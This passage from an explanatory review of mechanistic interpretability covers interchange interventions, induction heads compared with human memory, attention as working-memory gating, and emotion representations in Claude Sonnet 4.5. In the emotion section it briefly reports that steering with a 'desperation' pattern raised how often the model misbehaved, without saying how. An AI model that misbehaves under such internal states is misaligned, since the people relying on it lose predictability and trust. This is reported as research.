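4. Compare the answer with what the algorithm gives when S is 9 and c is still 3, which is 12.

This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts exactly which wrong answer the network should give.

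One pair of inputs is not enough, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so a network that first added b and c would also answer 12. Saving the activity from a run on (7, 5, 4) instead tells the possibilities apart:

| What the location holds | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (7, 5, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
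| a | 9 | 12 |
| b | 9 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 7 |
| a + b | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

For a perfect match, the network has to give the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely do, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tried

This score needs a baseline. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, a location with no effect on the answer still scores about 7%, because a + b is the same for about 7% of random pairs of inputs. The baseline can be far higher on true-or-false questions. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to swaps that change the algorithm's answer.

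The researchers applied the method to BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One hypothesis was that the model first works out how two matching phrases are related and then uses the result to compare the whole sentences. This held for a sizeable subset of 1,000 examples in BERT, but for far fewer in an older kind of network that did poorly at the task. Probes could decode the relation between two phrases at almost every location tested in BERT, but swaps showed that only a few locations affected the answer in the predicted way.

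### How much a high score means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number test on a small version of GPT-2 that they had trained to add perfectly. They could swap a, b and c separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model adds a and b first was only partly accurate, but it was more accurate than its rivals, perhaps because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to c when it processes b.

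The hypothesis that the network goes directly from the three numbers to their sum did score 100% in every layer. If researchers copy everything that determines the answer from one run into another, the second run gives the first run's answer. So researchers learn little from a perfect score if the hypothesis includes little detail about how the network works.

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They allow different algorithms for different inputs and report how many inputs a substantive algorithm explains. On a logic task, a single hypothesis could explain at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination of hypotheses explained 75%. Allowing several algorithms seems sensible for people too, since someone may round to add 38 + 49 and carry to add 36 + 47.

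Other researchers have used interchange interventions to look for familiar methods of arithmetic. *MIB* (2025) tested whether Llama represents the carry when it adds two-digit numbers, and initial results suggested that it does so in the middle layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although it might seem more natural to use circular representations like those found in networks trained on modular addition.

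### Induction heads and episodic memory

Induction heads are attention heads that copy material from earlier in the text. If a text contains "moon bread" and later "moon", an induction head finds the earlier "moon" and raises the probability of "bread". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) argues that these heads resemble human episodic memory, the memory for particular events.

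Psychologists often study episodic memory by asking people to recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. An influential model of this, called contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR), explains the pattern by a mental context that changes gradually as each word arrives:

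new context = ρ × old context + β × current word

With ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the context after "shirt, moon, bread" contains 0.6 of "bread", 0.48 of "moon" and 0.38 of "shirt". Neighbouring words have similar contexts, so recalling one word brings back a context that also fits its neighbours. A word enters the context only once it has appeared, so it is part of the contexts of later words but not earlier ones. This explains why recall tends to move forward. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list strictly in order.

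Ji-An and colleagues began by showing that CMR can be written as a two-layer transformer. The first step finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieves its context, and the second uses that context to find the word to recall. One known type of induction circuit has the same two steps but uses a word's position instead of its context.

They then measured how strongly heads in 12 models attended to words at different distances from the earlier occurrence, and fitted CMR to the results. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The best-fitting values of β for the models' heads were similar to those for people.

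Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. Models normally predict the 500th word of a text better than the 50th, because they have more context to draw on. In most of the models tested, ablating these heads reduced this advantage more than ablating random heads did. So these heads help the models use context, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be due to some property other than the heads' resemblance to human memory.

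Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the resemblance in models' output. They gave models from four families a list of 500 words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and looked at which word the models predicted would come next. People would favour the word that followed it in the list, then the word before it, then words two places away, and so on. Most of the models strongly favoured the word that followed it and treated nearly all the others alike. Llama showed almost no preference, and one Mistral model tended to repeat the word it had just been given.

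The two results are compatible. Ji-An and colleagues compared human recall with raw attention scores, but the transformer then exponentiates these scores, which greatly exaggerates the differences. A score of 5 gets over seven times the weight of a score of 3. The gradual pattern may therefore exist inside the attention head but have little effect on what the model does.

Induction heads help models recall items in order. When Bajaj and colleagues asked a Llama model to repeat a list of 14 letters, its chance of moving on to the correct next letter was 98%. This fell to 28% after they ablated 50 induction heads, but only to 90% after they ablated 50 others. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) likewise found that ablating induction heads, about 5% of all heads, removed the models' preference for neighbouring words.

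This looks more like reciting a list than remembering an event. The comparison with episodic memory adds the idea that a gradually changing context guides recall, which still needs a causal test. Researchers could save the supposed context as a model processes a repeated "moon" and insert it as the model processes a repeated "shirt". If the model works like CMR, the neighbours of "moon" should become more likely outputs, with the largest increase for the nearest ones. If it merely looks up a position, only the word after "moon" should become more likely.

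### Attention and the gating of working memory

Working memory holds information for current use, such as a phone number you are about to dial. In one standard account, an input gate controls what enters working memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored items a person uses. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would learn similar gating when trained on a task that requires it.

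The task has two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the model receives an instruction, a register and a symbol, and must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. Suppose register 0 holds 5 and register 1 holds 3. For "ignore, register 1, 4" the answer is "different", and register 1 still holds 3. For "store, register 0, 7" the answer is also "different", but register 0 now holds 7.

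Traylor and colleagues trained a transformer with only two layers, two attention heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks until it made no mistakes on new examples. Each attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and reads mostly from the positions whose keys match the query. The researchers paired keys with the input gate and queries with the output gate.

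The researchers tested each match by changing one word of the input and transferring only the resulting key or query into the original run. When they transferred the key from a version in which "store" had become "ignore", the model stopped attending to that step. When they transferred the query from a version with a question about the other register, the model looked up that register's symbol and compared it with the current one. The answer changed as predicted in every test example. This comes close to the standard of causal abstraction, because the researchers predicted the effect of each change instead of only showing that damaging the model worsens its performance.

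They then trained 20 more transformers that differed only in their random seed. Five learned the task perfectly, and three of these soon passed both tests every time. The other 15 got between 94% and 99.99% of answers right, but many failed the tests, with scores as low as 49%. So a network can do this task very well without the gating mechanism, or at least without the version the researchers tested for. As Shah and colleagues point out, a match in a single model shows at most that a match is possible.

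*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) objects that ordinary attention has no separate equivalent of the brain's gate. In the brain, a control circuit can hold information back or release it, and rewards can affect what it does. In a transformer, the same operation both ranks the earlier positions and retrieves their contents. The experiments answer part of this objection by showing that keys and queries can play separate roles. But a symbol that the transformer's "input gate" ignores stays in the text, with a key that makes later steps unlikely to read it. Traylor and colleagues also note that transformers can look back at any part of the input and so don't have the limits of human working memory.

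The name is useful in this case because it led to predictions about what keys and queries do, and these were right for some models. It is misleading if it suggests that the model has limited storage or a separate controller. The result also comes from tiny networks trained on one task, so it doesn't show that large language models use gating.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found 171 representations of emotions, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), similar emotions had similar representations, and the main differences between the representations roughly matched two dimensions psychologists use to describe human emotions, pleasantness and intensity. The model represented the current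 speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's.

The researchers intervened by steering the model, which means adding one of these patterns to its activity. This changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning internal states that work like emotions, whether or not the model feels anything.

Steering shows that the representations affect behaviour, but unlike the gating study, it doesn't test an algorithm taken from research on people. If a model misbehaves more when researchers add the pattern for desperation, the reason may be that it has learned from stories how desperate characters act. A novelist can use the same knowledge to write a desperate character without being desperate. The patterns for the current speaker overlap with those from stories about other people, which fits this explanation.

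Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal activity, from its content, which is what the activity represents. A blue patch on a map represents a lake but is not wet. Similarly, activity can represent fear without being a state that works like fear.

There has been a similar dispute about belief. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell found that a probe could often classify statements as true or false from a model's activity, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour, and showed that such probes did not generalise well. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the representations.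 Calling the state a belief was useful because critics could specify what else would have to be true of it.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) similarly argues that the emotion study reduces the function of emotions to categorising situations and shaping outputs, which is only a fragment of what emotions do in animals. It adds that a given human emotion does not have one consistent pattern of brain activity, so a consistent representation of each emotion in Claude is not obviously a similarity between Claude and humans.

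A stronger test would start from a claim that a theory of emotion makes about people. For example, someone who has narrowly avoided a car crash may stay tense for some time, even after the conversation has changed topic. Researchers could check whether the model's fear pattern also persists and affects unrelated tasks, or disappears as soon as the text is no longer about anything frightening.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* suggests that representations of emotion concepts may develop because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits. If so, the resemblance comes from copying people rather than from facing the same problems. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether we can learn about the brain's emotional computations from those of a language model.

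### When several algorithms fit the same network

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not identify a single algorithm. For example, a network might have three units that hold a, b and c, and an output that adds all three at once without first computing a + b. Researchers could still look for the sum S = a + b in the combined activity of the first two units, and move it from a run on (7, 5, 4) into a run on (1, 2, 3). This changes the combined activity from 3 to 12. If they leave the difference between the two units unchanged, the units go from 1 and 2 to 5.5 and 6.5. The network then outputs 5.5 + 6.5 + 3 = 15, as predicted by the hypothesis that it computes S first.

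This works for every pair of inputs, so the wrong hypothesis scores 100%, as do the hypotheses that the network first adds b and c, or a and c. A human algorithm could fit a network equally well and still not describe what the network does.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations that passed the usual tests. They found that more than one circuit could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activity.

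The problem is worse if researchers allow complicated mappings between the network and the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A flexible enough mapping could read the three numbers from the network's activity, do the addition itself, and produce new activity that leads to the predicted answer. On the task of choosing the right name after "John gave a drink to", their mappings reached 100% accuracy even with language models that had random connection strengths and could not do the task at all.

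One reply is to restrict the mapping. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows only linear mappings, so each part of the algorithm must correspond to a set of directions in the network's activity. This stops the mapping from doing complicated calculations, but it may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. The restriction also doesn't help with the three-unit network, where the misleading match was linear.

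Other checks do help in that case. Researchers could try rival hypotheses at the same location, as Pîslar and colleagues did. In the three-unit network, they could also swap a on its own, which should be impossible if the location held only a + b. Another warning sign is that the swap produced values of 5.5 and 6.5, although the units hold only whole numbers in normal use.

To check whether a good match comes from the mapping rather than the network, researchers can fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, such as fitting it on numbers up to 7 and testing it on 8 and 9. They can also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network. If the untrained network scores just as high, the trained network's score is not evidence of what it has learned.

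A different reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough for practical purposes if it lets us predict and control a network. Williams and colleagues similarly reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. In work with sparse autoencoders, one feature from a small autoencoder often splits into several narrower features in a larger one. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only if one set of features has to be the correct one.

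This is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it makes comparisons with people harder. If several decompositions are acceptable, a researcher can choose the one that makes the model look most human. It would be fairer to choose the human algorithm and at least one rival in advance, then test them on cases where their predictions differ. Williams and colleagues recommend looking at unusual cases and patterns of breakdown for much the same reason.

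### A checklist for claims about mechanism

Hu and colleagues set out five principles for moving from a finding about part of a network to a claim about its mechanism. They add a principle zero, which applies to the other five, that what researchers find depends partly on how they measure it. The table lists the principles as questions, with answers for the gating study, which satisfies the principles better than the other two cases do.

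| Principle | Question | Attention and gating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0. Measurement | Would another reasonable method give the same result? | The attention patterns and the interventions agree |
| 1. Object of explanation | Are these the right parts to study, or would smaller, larger or more spread-out ones explain more? | Keys and queries had different effects, which ablating whole heads would have hidden |
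| 2. Use | Does the network use the information, or does it merely contain it? | Changing keys or queries changed the answers |
| 3. Role | What does the part do, beyond having some effect? | Keys controlled which steps the model could read later, and queries controlled which register it looked up |
| 4. Organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? | The first layer gathers the details of each step, and the second searches among the steps |
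| 5. Invariance | What stays the same in other networks or conditions? | Many of the 20 retrained networks failed the tests for gating |

There is good evidence that models use induction heads, but it is unclear whether these heads play the role CMR describes. Similarly, steering in the emotion study shows an effect but does not show which human process, if any, the representations reproduce.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with an area of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. So either side can maintain the planned movement and restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown this. Ablating attention heads separately and then together could reveal similar redundancy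 in language models.

They intend the principles to be revisited, not worked through once as a checklist. A bad result on one question may be a reason to return to an earlier one. For instance, the networks that did Traylor and colleagues' task well but failed the gating tests may rely on parts that nobody examined, which is a reason to ask again what the right object of explanation is.

Hu and colleagues also consider inferences from a model to the world outside it, and regard a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses that need independent evidence. Ji-An and colleagues suggest one such hypothesis about human memory. In another type of induction circuit, each word carries a record of the word before it, so the model can get from "moon" to "bread" without retrieving the position of "moon" in the list. If people sometimes remember this way, they should sometimes know which word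 came next without being able to say where in the list it was, and psychologists could test that without a language model.
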